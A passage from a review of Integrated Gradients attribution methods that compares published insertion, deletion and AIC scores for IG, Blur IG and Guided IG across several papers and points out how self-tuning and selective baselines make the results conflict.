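Each of these papers reports that its own method performs best overall, partly because authors can tune their own method. Kim and colleagues tried six values of Spectral IG's main setting on the same nine combinations that appear in their results, and Myana and colleagues tried values of $\tau$ from 0.001 to 1,000. The rival methods mostly ran with standard settings. The papers also rarely compare the newest methods with each other. Kim and colleagues left out IDGI, while Myana and colleagues included it but left out IG², Manifold IG and Spectral IG. Neither team tested XRAI.

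The scores for Blur IG and Guided IG are more useful here, because none of these authors had a reason to favour one over the other. These are insertion scores on ImageNet, with a black baseline for IG and Guided IG:

| Test | Network | IG | Blur IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | InceptionV3 | 0.348 | 0.305 | 0.368 |
| Singhi and Kumari | InceptionV3 | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.160 |
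| Kim and colleagues | InceptionV3 | 0.307 | 0.396 | 0.379 |
| Myana and colleagues | ResNet101 | 0.395 | 0.310 | 0.381 |
| Myana and colleagues | ViT-Base | 0.535 | 0.569 | 0.493 |

On InceptionV3, Guided IG beats IG in all three tests, by 0.02 to 0.07. Blur IG does worse than IG in two of the tests but beats both IG and Guided IG in the third. Guided IG does worse than IG on the other two networks, and the order of Blur IG and Guided IG is reversed on ViT-Base, a vision transformer.

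The deletion results conflict more sharply. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Guided IG and Blur IG both beat IG on all three ImageNet networks. Myana and colleagues found that Guided IG did worse than IG on all six networks in their main table, while Blur IG did better on three and worse on three.

Yang and colleagues and Myana and colleagues both measured AIC with MS-SSIM, using 200 steps and a black baseline for Guided IG, but their rankings conflict. Yang and colleagues found Guided IG ahead of Blur IG on all 11 of their classifiers, while Myana and colleagues found Blur IG ahead on all six of theirs. Different networks cannot easily explain all of the conflict, because both teams tested a 101-layer ResNet, though not the same version. On that ResNet, Guided IG led by 0.243 to 0.215 in Yang and colleagues' test, and Blur IG led by 0.635 to 0.550 in Myana and colleagues' test.
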